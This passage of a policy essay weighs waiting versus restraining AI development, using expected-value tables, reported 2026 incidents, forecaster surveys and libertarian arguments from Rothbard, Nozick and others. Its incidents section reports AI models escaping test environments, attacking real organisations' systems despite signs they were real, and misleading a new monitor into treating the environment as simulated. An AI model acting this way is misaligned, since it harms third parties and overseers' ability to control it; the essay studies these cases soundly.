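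The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when one option is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Both sides can appeal to this result. Newsom and Casado wanted to wait before regulating, while companies went on building, and supporters of a moratorium want to wait before building. Nobody can undo a takeover by a superintelligence, whereas a government can lift a halt after two years. Deaths from delayed cures are irreversible too, but they build up month by month, so a government that learns the halt was a mistake can prevent most of them by lifting it.

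### What a warning is worth

The value of waiting depends on how often a dangerous system would give a warning. The maximin table uses invented values of 100 for a successful AGI, 0 for the world as it is and −1,000 for extinction. If there is a 10% chance that the system is deadly, building it without looking for warnings has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, which is slightly worse than the 0 from a ban that holds.

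Suppose the company proceeds in steps, and half the time a deadly system does some minor, recoverable harm first. If that happens, everyone stops for good. The expected value is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 40, which is better than either building blindly or banning. The table shows how this value changes with the chance of a warning and the badness of extinction, while a ban always has an expected value of 0.

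| Chance that a deadly system gives a warning | Value of proceeding in steps, extinction at −1,000 | The same, extinction at −10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | −910 |
| 50% | 40 | −410 |
| 90% | 80 | −10 |
| 100% | 90 | 90 |

So if someone thinks extinction is ten times worse than is assumed in the first column, they should reject waiting even if nine in ten deadly systems would give a warning.

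How people respond to a warning matters as much as the warning itself. If they act on only half the warnings, the value of proceeding in steps falls from 40 to 15, and if they act on one in five, proceeding in steps is no better than a ban. False alarms also reduce this value, from 40 to 31 if a tenth of safe systems set off the warning and people abandon them.

The example also shows that an absence of warnings is only weak evidence of safety. If a deadly system gives a warning half the time and none has appeared, the chance that the system is deadly falls from 10% to about 5%.

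A laboratory test that exposes a dangerous tendency is as useful a warning as actual harm, provided that the test comes in time and people believe the result.

### The incidents of 2026

Some of the evidence people were waiting for arrived in 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real systems. The UK's AI Security Institute also saw a Claude model take unauthorised actions on the live internet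 during its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In September, Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident. All four happened during tests of hacking skill. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. It now concluded that the models had disregarded strong evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model correctly identified its target as a real company in its written reasoning, but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped once it worked out that the systems were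 real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

The clearest case of advanced AI having "acted" would be an AI that attacks people without instructions from anyone. These models had been told to attack something, though not these victims, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide. That puts them somewhere between a faulty tool and an agent with aims of its own. The company in the training-run example has no victims so far, but several real developers now do.

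Supporters of waiting can cite much of this evidence. The harm was small, the companies disclosed it, and Anthropic says its newer models behave better. When Anthropic recreated the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. The second premise, that harm starts small, held for this type of failure.

The evidence supports the third premise less well. Anthropic's pre-release audits had found no sign of misalignment this severe. The earliest incident took place in January and came to light only in August. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and when it tested a new monitor on the worst case, the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration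 rather than misaligned goals, and had later backed away from that explanation. Lawmakers who wanted to respond to the evidence therefore started with a misleading account of it.

The 2026 failures also left traces. If a model behaves recklessly and does not conceal it, the behavior will eventually appear in someone's logs. But a model that hides its aims until it is strong enough to succeed, which is what people like Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most, might cause no small incidents at all. The 2026 cases are therefore good evidence about unconcealed recklessness but hardly any evidence about hidden aims.

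Anthropic itself cites the difficulty of predicting such behaviour as a reason to pace frontier development.

### Low risk, for now

In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing from the review.

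People who favour waiting can take this as confirmation that there is no emergency and still time to learn, while people who favour restraint see a safety margin that shrinks with every more capable model. Both readings are reasonable, because the first is about July's models and the second is about their successors. If the models are safe because they are weak, waiting works only if somebody notices when they are no longer weak.

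We have good reason to doubt that anyone will notice promptly. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model can do, but judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be told apart. In that risk report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

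Anthropic had also set an early-warning threshold for automated AI research, which is the most careful way to wait for evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public can't check this, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that METR found most informative on the grounds that it could help rival developers. Even for the experts who saw it, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and in November they still could not say for sure whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

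The fourth premise is that institutions respond in time. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law is narrower and mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A year is quick for legislation, but if the AI Futures Project is even roughly right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a legislature that begins work after the first clear warning might not finish until the systems it wants to regulate already exist.

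### Why estimates of catastrophe differ so much

The example above assumed a 10% chance that the system is deadly. Published estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from well under 1% to near certainty.

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents were asked only about this outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so many respondents probably had no settled number in mind. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, Severin Field (2025) found that 78% thought technical researchers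 should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The least concerned were the least familiar with basic AI safety concepts.

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, give much lower figures. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which participants debated in teams for months and could win prizes for accuracy and persuasive arguments. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI specialists' was 3%. In 2025 the institute checked the short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the 0.38% less, though people can underestimate how fast a technology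 will advance without being wrong about its danger.

Individuals' estimates are the hardest to interpret because nobody can see how they arrived at them. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include many outcomes short of extinction. A year later the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him whether AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares, writing as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei came no closer to answering than saying the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". Soares and Yudkowsky regard extinction as all but certain if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. Their estimate is conditional, so someone who shared it but expected a global ban to succeed would give a low figure for extinction by 2100.

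Some of the spread therefore comes from people answering different questions, but a large disagreement remains when they answer the same one. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics to discuss the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median estimate was around 20% and the sceptics' around 0.1%, and weeks of discussion hardly moved either. The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups' estimates closer. One of the best it found would be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. This weakens the argument for waiting, because it suggests that several more years of evidence might leave careful people about as divided as they are now.

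### Does deep uncertainty favour going ahead?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) argues that such numbers are an illusion. Nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and he thinks nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He therefore calls every specific scenario, including extinction, a "distant possibility". He also thinks people who argue about extinction for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to picture than the many adjustments that would keep a changed world working. Cowen supports work on alignment and has funded some, but thinks "we should take the plunge".

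In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen moves from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". Alexander considers three arguments that might justify this step. The first is that inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the starting estimate of the danger should be very low. He answers that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors, and that this comparison gives a starting estimate near 100%. The second is that extinction is only one possibility among a hundred. He answers that, by the same reasoning, a 100-mile alien starship approaching Earth would be nothing to worry about, since anyone can list a hundred things it might do. The third is that people should treat a danger as zero until somebody proves it, which is how, on Alexander's account, some doctors reasoned at the start of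 the coronavirus pandemic.

Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. But the essay's rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it 50%, has the same weakness as Bognar's approach, because the answer depends on how people divide up the outcomes. Alexander based his own figure at the time, 33%, on thinking about AI in particular, not on that rule.

Alexander also leaves out what may be Cowen's better argument. Cowen imagines someone asking whether you would board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land. He replies that staying on the ground is not an option, because decades of American dominance and slow technological change are ending anyway. Without AI, he argues, people would face the upheaval and "quite possibly get nothing in return".

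The risk from AI doesn't have to be low for this argument to hold, but the alternative must be risky too. The argument also depends on comparing the two options, which Cowen does by predicting that AI's benefits will considerably outweigh its harms, that it could extend American dominance, and that it will help with other existential risks. If nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical technology, those predictions are as doubtful as the prediction of extinction, and a thorough agnostic has no more reason to proceed with AI than to refuse it.

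### Rules that produce evidence

Calls for "evidence-based" AI policy multiplied during the fight over SB 1047. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, observed that many came from people who doubted catastrophic risks, and that the calls implied leaving those risks alone until more was known. In the academic version, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence.

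Casper and colleagues answered in 2025 that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many depend on the industry for money. The record cannot include kinds of failure that have not happened yet, and a run of successes can mislead, as it did when the space shuttle Challenger exploded after nine successful launches. To delay regulation, tobacco and fossil fuel companies kept demanding more evidence long after the danger was clear.

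Casper and colleagues also point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not originally disclose. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but it does not make its argument wrong.

Most usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet. Process rules generate knowledge that regulators lack, so ignorance is a reason to adopt them now, even though it can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. The paper lists fifteen process rules, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Without such rules, companies tend to leave dangers undocumented, because lawyers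 warn them that a plaintiff could use the documents in court.

By mid-2025 the two camps had moved closer. Prominent advocates of evidence-based policy were urging governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers. They also proposed "if-then" rules, under which lawmakers agree in advance how to respond if specific evidence appears. People can agree on such a response even if they disagree about whether the evidence will ever appear.

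Process rules would have helped with much of what went wrong in 2026. Outside investigators with a legal right to the logs might have found the January incident sooner, and the public might have seen more of METR's evidence. If-then rules would make the fourth premise more plausible, because the legislature would have done its work beforehand. But they need a test for when the condition is met, and the dispute over Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows how hard it is to write one. The threshold also needs to stay fixed, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates the company's own threshold for automated research. The report lists among its limitations that dangerous capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If either is true, a model could pass every test even after reaching the point where the rule should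 have stopped it.

Process rules burden companies less than a ban would, but a company that refuses to disclose its logs would still face fines or a court order, even if it has never harmed anyone.

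## Non-aggression, threats and the right not to be put at risk

A rights-based libertarian would object to such a fine for the same reason as to a ban. The argument has three premises:

1. People may use force only against someone who has started or threatened force. This is the non-aggression principle.
2. A developer who has harmed no one has neither started nor threatened force.
3. A ban is force, because the state backs it with fines, seizures and prison.

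If all three are true, a ban is wrong however many lives it might save, and so is any other compulsory restraint.

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise, and utilitarians reject the first. A libertarian who wants to restrain developers will usually attack the second.

Several leading developers can no longer strictly be said to have harmed no one, because in 2026 their models broke into other organisations' computers. The victims can demand compensation, but the intrusions don't by themselves justify a ban, just as a builder who breaks a neighbour's window may go on building after paying for it. To justify stopping the next training run, supporters of a ban have to show that the run itself is a threat.

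### Rothbard's test for a threat

The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted private firms to replace the state, set a strict test for when a threat justifies force. The threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" and take the form of an overt act (*The Ethics of Liberty*, quoted in Kinsella 2006, *The Limits of Armchair Theorizing*). *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (Rothbard 1982) applies the same idea to the law of assault. Smith may shoot first if Jones pulls out a gun and points it at him, but not if Jones only frowns at him from across the street, even if Smith is terrified of frowns and sincerely expects an attack. Insults, vague threats about the future and merely owning a weapon don't meet the test either.

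Rothbard's main reason was that a looser test would excuse almost any use of state power. American supporters of Prohibition had defended it as protection for people and property, arguing that alcohol makes crime more likely. Rothbard argued, in a passage reproduced by Mises Daily, that the same logic would let the state force everyone to take vitamins, since people who lack them become irritable and irritable people commit more crimes.

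Rothbard was also concerned about the victims of mistaken self-defence. In the American case *Courvoisier v. Raymond* (1896), a storekeeper facing a rioting mob mistakenly shot a plainclothes policeman who was coming to help him. The appeals court sided with the storekeeper because his mistake was reasonable. Rothbard preferred the trial jury's decision for the policeman, who had not threatened anyone. By that reasoning, a government that shuts down a harmless AI project wrongs the company, even if the government's fears were reasonable.

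Another of Rothbard's reasons is more doubtful. He accepts that waiting for an overt act leaves people more exposed to attack, but says it also protects them from nervous neighbours who would attack them first. He concludes that the law can only move risk from one person to another, not reduce it overall. He adds that risk is subjective, so nobody can measure it or compare one person's with another's. Yet he approves of insurance, and insurers set premiums by comparing risks numerically. His claim that risk can't be measured is more plausible for AGI, which has no track record. Even so, if a training run really carried a 10% chance of killing everyone, stopping it would remove far more danger than it created for innocent developers.

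Rothbard's own remark that one group may not decide "that another group should be forced into assuming their risks" also counts against the developers. He was thinking of people who make others guarantee their incomes, but critics accuse AI companies of something similar, forcing their risks on other people.

When it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression, Rothbard wants the courts to do nothing. The plaintiff must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant caused an invasion of person or property, and a statistical correlation is not enough. A case against the training run could not meet this standard, because the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 would alone be enough for reasonable doubt. But the standard seems too strict in general. Rothbard did not accept the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers as proof that smoking causes it,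 although the link was well established by 1982. A court that followed him would allow dangers that are far better understood than AI.

### From a raised fist to a training run

The table applies Rothbard's test to six cases. The probabilities for the training runs are assumptions.

| Case | Does anyone intend harm? | Is there an overt act against someone? | Chance of serious harm if nobody steps in | Does the test allow force? |
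|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man raises his fist at you | Yes | Yes | High | Yes |
| A neighbour who hates you has bought poison and noted when you eat | Yes | No, only preparation | High | No |
| A neighbour runs a home-made nuclear reactor without containment | No | No | High | No |
| An airliner flies over your house | No | No | Tiny | No |
| A company starts a training run that might kill everyone | No | No | 1% for each person alive | No |
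| A company starts a more dangerous run | No | No | 10% for each person alive | No |

If a man raises his fist at you, you may defend yourself before he hits you. He may be bluffing, so even this case involves some uncertainty, but he has begun an act aimed at you.

The poisoner is a harder case for Rothbard. He quotes the legal theorist Randy Barnett, who held that force may repel only an act that goes beyond "mere preparation, remote from time and place of the intended crime". Buying poison is preparation, so if the test is taken literally, the victim must wait until the poison is in the food, when it may be too late to notice. Some libertarians don't require the threat to be immediate when there is strong evidence of a plan to kill. A correspondent whom Kinsella quotes thinks that a threat to kill someone in ten years can justify force now, and Kinsella notes that Barnett later defended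 a principle of "extended self-defense".

Neither a developer nor the reactor's owner has such a plan. But a follower of Rothbard can't easily put much weight on this, because Rothbard believed in strict liability, under which someone who invades another person's body or property is responsible even if they did it by accident. He also reports that Barnett came to regard the mention of intent as an error. The reactor's owner is therefore safe from interference only because no radiation has crossed the fence yet. If the neighbours may stop the poisoner because waiting would make defence impossible, they seem to have the same reason to stop the reactor.

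Almost everyone thinks airliners should be free to fly over people's homes. The danger to each person below is minute, and if a plane crashes, someone will be left to sue the airline. Strict liability works well in such cases because it leaves people free to act and makes them pay for any damage. It would not work after an extinction, because there would be no one left to sue and no court to hear the case.

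The training run is as well-meant as the flight but far more dangerous. A 10% risk is like pointing a revolver with ten chambers and one bullet at every living person and pulling the trigger once; for a 1% risk, the revolver has a hundred chambers. A defender of Rothbard can answer that pointing a gun is an act against a particular victim, whereas training a model is not. That difference is real, but it does not distinguish a flight with a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing you from a training run with a one-in-ten chance. The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski has criticised the non-aggression principle for this all-or-nothing approach to risk.

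Kinsella doubts that theorists can settle such questions by theory alone. He expects juries and judges to work out how credible and immediate a threat must be, guided by principle, custom and precedent. That is sensible for threats and trespasses, because courts hear many such cases. But if a superintelligence goes badly wrong, there might be no later cases in which courts could apply what they learned.

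### How Nozick deals with risk

Robert Nozick faced the problem of risk more directly in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He tries to show in the book that a minimal state could arise without violating anybody's rights. In his account, people hire firms to protect them, one firm or alliance comes to dominate each area, and it stops outsiders from using unreliable methods of justice against its customers. Those outsiders may not have wronged anyone, so Nozick has to explain how it can be right to stop people from doing something that is merely risky.

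Nozick pictures rights as a boundary around a person and their property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he surprisingly asks whether people might cross that boundary without consent as long as they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the other person no worse off.

Nozick gives several reasons to forbid some boundary crossings even when the person crossing would pay compensation. One is that nobody can compensate a person for being killed. Another is that when the two parties can negotiate beforehand, their agreement is the best guide to a fair price, so it is better to require consent.

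Fear is another reason to prohibit an act rather than allow it with compensation. Suppose anyone may break a stranger's arm and pay for it afterwards. If a thousand people fear this and it happens to one of them, the victim is compensated but the other 999 get nothing for their fear. A prohibition spares all of them. People who are afraid of AI are in a similar position, since a promise to compensate victims later does nothing for their fear now.

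Nozick then asks how small a chance of harm can be and still violate someone's rights. He could not see a principled way for the natural-rights tradition to say which probabilities are too high. Multiplying the harm by its probability and forbidding only what exceeds a fixed level would conflict with the tradition's view that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a certain loss of one cent violates rights, then so, it seems, should a one-in-a-million chance of destroying a $10,000 car, which has the same expected cost.

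A ban on every risk would need no threshold, but it would also forbid driving. Nozick thought a society with such a ban would "ill fit a picture of a free society".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick's solution divides risky activities into three groups. People may suppress reckless acts that create substantial risks. They must allow acts that are no riskier than their own. They may forbid acts of intermediate risk only if they compensate whoever the prohibition disadvantages. For example, if the other drivers in a town stop a man with epilepsy from driving, they owe him compensation, such as help with taxi fares. Nozick did not extend this to someone who wants to play Russian roulette on strangers, because that, unlike driving, is not a common activity that plays an important part in people's lives.

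What an AI company is owed if its training run is stopped depends on which group the run falls into. A run with a 10% chance of killing everyone looks reckless, so people could stop it without compensating the company. A run with a one-in-a-million chance might belong in the middle group. Nozick gives no number that divides the groups, so the threshold problem returns. Even in the middle group, the company might receive little, because Nozick requires compensation only for disadvantage, and a large firm that can keep selling its existing models may not be disadvantaged much. Patients waiting for a cure may lose the most from a ban, but his rule does not cover them because it compensates only those whom the ban forbids to take risks.

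### Warren's critique

The philosopher Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, thinks this solution concedes too much. Warren agrees with Rothbard, who wrote that once people may use force against "risky" activities, "the sky is the limit". Nozick even lets the dominant firm prohibit procedures when it lacks the information to judge how reliable they are. Applied to AI, this rule would let a government stop a training run merely because nobody knew how dangerous it was, which is close to the prohibitory version of the precautionary principle.

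A defender of Nozick could reply that all self-defence involves guessing at probabilities. A homeowner facing a burglar with a gun can't be certain that the gun is real or loaded. Warren accepts this but holds that the burglar differs in kind from a risky activity, because the burglar has begun an aggressive act. Warren would therefore allow force against the burglar, but not against known robbers who meet for pizza, since they have only made a robbery more likely. Warren refuses to define aggression by any level of probability.

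Warren also objects to the compensation. If the company never agreed to a price, there is no market price for what it has lost, and few libertarians believe in a just price independent of the market. Nozick's view also seems to imply that an offer of compensation is enough even if the other party refuses it.

These are good objections to Nozick, but Warren's alternative leaves it unclear whether a training run is covered. In a footnote, Warren concedes that a rule against aggressive acts would not obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". A frontier training run is much more like a dangerous experiment than a robbery or a meal among robbers. Elsewhere Warren says it is acceptable to kill a mad scientist to save the world. That would apply to a developer who was plainly about to destroy the world, but the developers in this dispute sincerely expect to do good and, on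 most published estimates, will probably not kill anyone.

Warren also discusses an exception for imminent catastrophe, about which natural-rights theorists disagree. Nozick left open whether people may violate rights to avert a "catastrophic moral horror". The exception would weaken the first premise of the argument against a ban, that force may be used only against aggressors. Its scope depends on how likely the catastrophe must be. If it must be certain, the exception will hardly ever apply to AI. If a 10% chance is enough, supporters of the exception need to explain why 1% is not, a question Nozick could not answer.

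### A dilemma about strictness

"Locke, Stock, and Peril", by the philosopher Peter Railton, uses pollution and risk to argue against picturing people as surrounded by boundaries like those of property. *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel 2012) develops this criticism with an imaginary pollutant. Cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories all produce it, and its only effect is to make people's skin itch once a year. If people own their skin and nobody may damage what another person owns without consent, every driver violates the rights of everyone who itches.

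The non-aggression principle is even harder to apply to risks. According to Sobel's *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*, libertarians commonly hold that no infringement is too small to count and that all infringements are equally hard to justify. Together, these commitments would forbid a flight that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of crashing into you, and even throwing a stick for a dog, since the stick might hit somebody. A post on Econlib similarly argues that if the carbon dioxide in one person's breath is too trivial to be aggression, a factory owner can say the same of the factory's smoke.

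Saying that only risks that end in harm violate rights does not help much, because it would excuse someone who played Russian roulette on you and hit an empty chamber.

Sobel's own solution is to let rights vary in strength. You may borrow my tennis racket without asking if that is the only way to save Joe's life, but you may not take my kidney. This view still differs from utilitarianism, because it could forbid harming one person to spare others five times as much harm. At that ratio, if AGI carried a 1% risk of killing all 8 billion people, it would have to save more than 400 million lives to justify the 80 million expected deaths, whereas a utilitarian would require just over 80 million.

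A libertarian who accepts this solution has to weigh costs and benefits, which rights were supposed to make unnecessary. The solution also weakens the company's protection against a ban, because the company's right to use its computers would vary in strength too, and a data centre seems much more like a tennis racket than like a kidney.

Defenders of self-ownership have tried to avoid this result. Eric Mack, in "Elbow Room for Rights" (2015), argues that rights exist so that people can live in their own way, and that it would be self-defeating to define them so strictly that nobody could move without violating someone else's. His approach explains why flights and campfires are permissible without adding up their benefits. It does not obviously protect the training run, because most people can live as they choose without building a superintelligence, and being killed by one would prevent them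 from living as they choose. Sobel, in a reply to Mack, worries that a right to live in one's own way is too vague to settle difficult cases.

In *Duty-Sensitive Self-Ownership*, Bryan (2020) argues that people's authority over their own bodies is limited by the duties they owe to others. On this view, it is permissible to bump into a man against his will to save a million lives because he would have a duty to put up with being bumped, not because the total benefit exceeds the harm. A supporter of AGI would then have to argue that ordinary people have an enforceable duty to bear a 1% chance of death so that others might be cured, which is much harder to believe than a duty to put up with a bump. A supporter of restraint would have to show that the company has a duty to stop, which is easier if stopping would cost it only money.

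Other defenders accept that the boundary is vague. Flanigan (2020), in *Boundary Problems and Self-Ownership*, argues that the theory can be right even if nobody can say exactly where an acceptable risk becomes an unacceptable one. Similarly, people use the word "bald" competently without knowing exactly how few hairs make a person bald. Flanigan suggests a norm of caution, under which people should not impose a risk if they are reasonably unsure whether it is acceptable.

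The training run is a good candidate for such caution. However, a government that is unsure whether it may use force could apply the same norm to itself and leave the company alone, as Rothbard would want. A follower of Flanigan could say that caution matters more for the party that might do the greater and less reversible harm, but that again means comparing harms. Flanigan also admits to having no answer to the problem that "reasonably unsure" is itself vague.

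Much earlier, Rabinowitz (1978) argued in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* that it is a mistake to judge each risky act separately. In ordinary life everyone both creates risks and bears them, so public rules can share out permissions to take risks. Rabinowitz suggests that democratic procedures should decide who makes those rules. This fits driving well, because most people who face danger from cars also drive or ride in them. With AI the exchange is far less equal, because a handful of companies create the risk and about 8 billion people bear it.

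Judging acts separately also misses how risks add up. If five companies each train a system with an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the total risk is about 4.9%. A rule that allowed anyone to impose a risk of up to 2% would permit all five.

### Is building AGI itself aggression?

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, turns the libertarian argument against AI companies. It argues that people may risk their own lives on a bet that would make them a fortune, but they need permission to risk everyone else's, and AI companies have not asked for it. The essay answers the objection that everyone would benefit if the bet paid off by comparing deployment to drugging a short-sighted stranger in an alley and performing laser eye surgery. Even if the operation went perfectly, the stranger could legitimately complain that they had no choice.

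Bostrom's analogy to a heart patient who chooses risky surgery can obscure the fact that humanity, unlike the patient, has not consented to the risk. Even if the odds are good, a libertarian can ask who gave AI developers permission to impose it.

The essay also argues more broadly that building even an aligned AGI would be aggression, because its creator's values would reshape the world and many people would hate the result. The author imagines explaining the plan to each of the 8 billion people alive and giving each a gun to stop it, and guesses that the creator would be dead before the hundredth person.

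A commenter answered that the simplest version of this argument would also apply to industrialisation, which transformed the lives of billions of people who had no say in it. The commenter wrote that it might in some sense be right to call that aggression, but that acting on this view might have done more harm than good. Technological progress has greatly improved people's lives, and a liberal society lets people build and sell new technologies within the law. If one company's AGI serves only that company, another company can sell one that serves its customers.

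The reply works well against the broader claim, and Rothbard would have agreed with it. In his example, a manufacturer invents a better razor blade and ruins a competitor. This is not aggression, because the competitor has no right to the money customers choose to spend. The same is true when people's jobs or traditions lose out to AI, as long as nobody uses force against them. The argument does not cover an AGI that enforced its creator's values on everyone.

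But the commenter set aside concerns about alignment, so the reply does not address the risk of death. Early factories killed people, and their smoke crossed property lines, but no factory owner was taking a substantial chance of killing everyone. The charge of aggression is therefore much more convincing for the risk of extinction than for social change, and its strength depends on the size of that risk.

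Requiring consent from everyone put at risk is too demanding as a general rule, because it would give each of 8 billion people a veto over every activity that might endanger them. The rule would also be hard to apply to AGI alone. A ban on AGI would stop willing patients from buying treatments from willing sellers, and they have not consented to the ban either.

Warren allows, with some hesitation, that hypothetical consent may be enough when nobody can ask the person, as when a doctor treats a passenger who has passed out on a plane. But most people alive today can be asked about AI and have opinions about it. A vote would show what the majority wants, but a rights-based libertarian would not treat it as the minority's consent.

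### Is the AI the innocent party?

Some people might say that opposing AI before it has done harm is unjust to the AI, as it would be unjust to imprison a person for a crime they had not committed. This argument is separate from the one about developers, and it works only if the AI can have rights.

Nozick lists several characteristics that might explain why people have rights, including sentience, self-consciousness, rationality, free will, a soul and the ability to guide one's behaviour by moral principles. He adds the ability to shape one's life according to an overall plan. None of these, except perhaps a soul, seems to require a biological body, so an AI might qualify one day. But it is uncertain whether any current system is sentient, and good answers to a philosopher's questions would not settle it.

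Even if a future AI would have rights, declining to create it does not violate them, because before training there is nobody to wrong. Couples who decide not to have children likewise do not wrong the children they might have had. Warren notes a related complication about consent, that the being whose rights might be at stake does not exist before conception. A moratorium on new training runs therefore cannot be unjust to systems that are never created, although it may be unjust to developers or customers.

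Restraining an existing system is different because, if it had rights like a person's, deleting it, confining it or retraining it to have other aims would need a justification. A mere suspicion that it might attack someday would not meet Rothbard's test. Pausing it and storing its weights would be easier to defend than deleting it, since people could restart it if their fears proved groundless.

People may sometimes defend themselves even against someone who is not to blame. Nozick imagines that you are trapped at the bottom of a well and somebody throws a man down it. The man will crush you unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Nozick does not settle whether you may fire. A misaligned AI would be somewhat like the falling man, because it did not choose its training, just as he did not choose to fall. But the man is already falling towards you, so the example is little help in deciding whether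 people may confine an AI that has not threatened anyone.

Defenders of AI companies cannot easily argue both that the AI is innocent and that a ban would violate the company's property rights. If the system is a person with rights, the company cannot own it, and selling its labour without its consent looks like slavery. Treating the AI as a responsible person could also weaken the case for holding its maker liable, since Rothbard thought that employers should not answer for wrongs their employees commit without orders. If the AI is only a machine, the company that runs it is responsible for what it does.

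A half-finished training run is harder to classify, because stopping it is partly a refusal to create something and partly an interference with something that already exists. If the half-trained system might have rights, the company could keep the weights rather than delete them.

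## Making developers pay for the risk they impose

Some libertarians would let a developer start its training run but charge it for the risk it imposes on others. Similarly, airlines may fly over people's homes without asking, as long as they pay for any damage. Under this approach to AI, officials would not have to decide whether AGI should exist, and a developer that found a safer method would pay less.

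### What lawsuits can deter

The simplest way to make developers pay is to hold them liable after harm occurs. A haulage firm that expects to pay for crashes will buy better brakes whenever they cost less than the crashes they prevent, without a regulator needing to know anything about brakes. The legal economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) names four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

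Liability works fairly well for ordinary AI harms, because developers know more about their models than officials do and courts don't have to act until somebody gets hurt. But no company could pay damages for a million deaths, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

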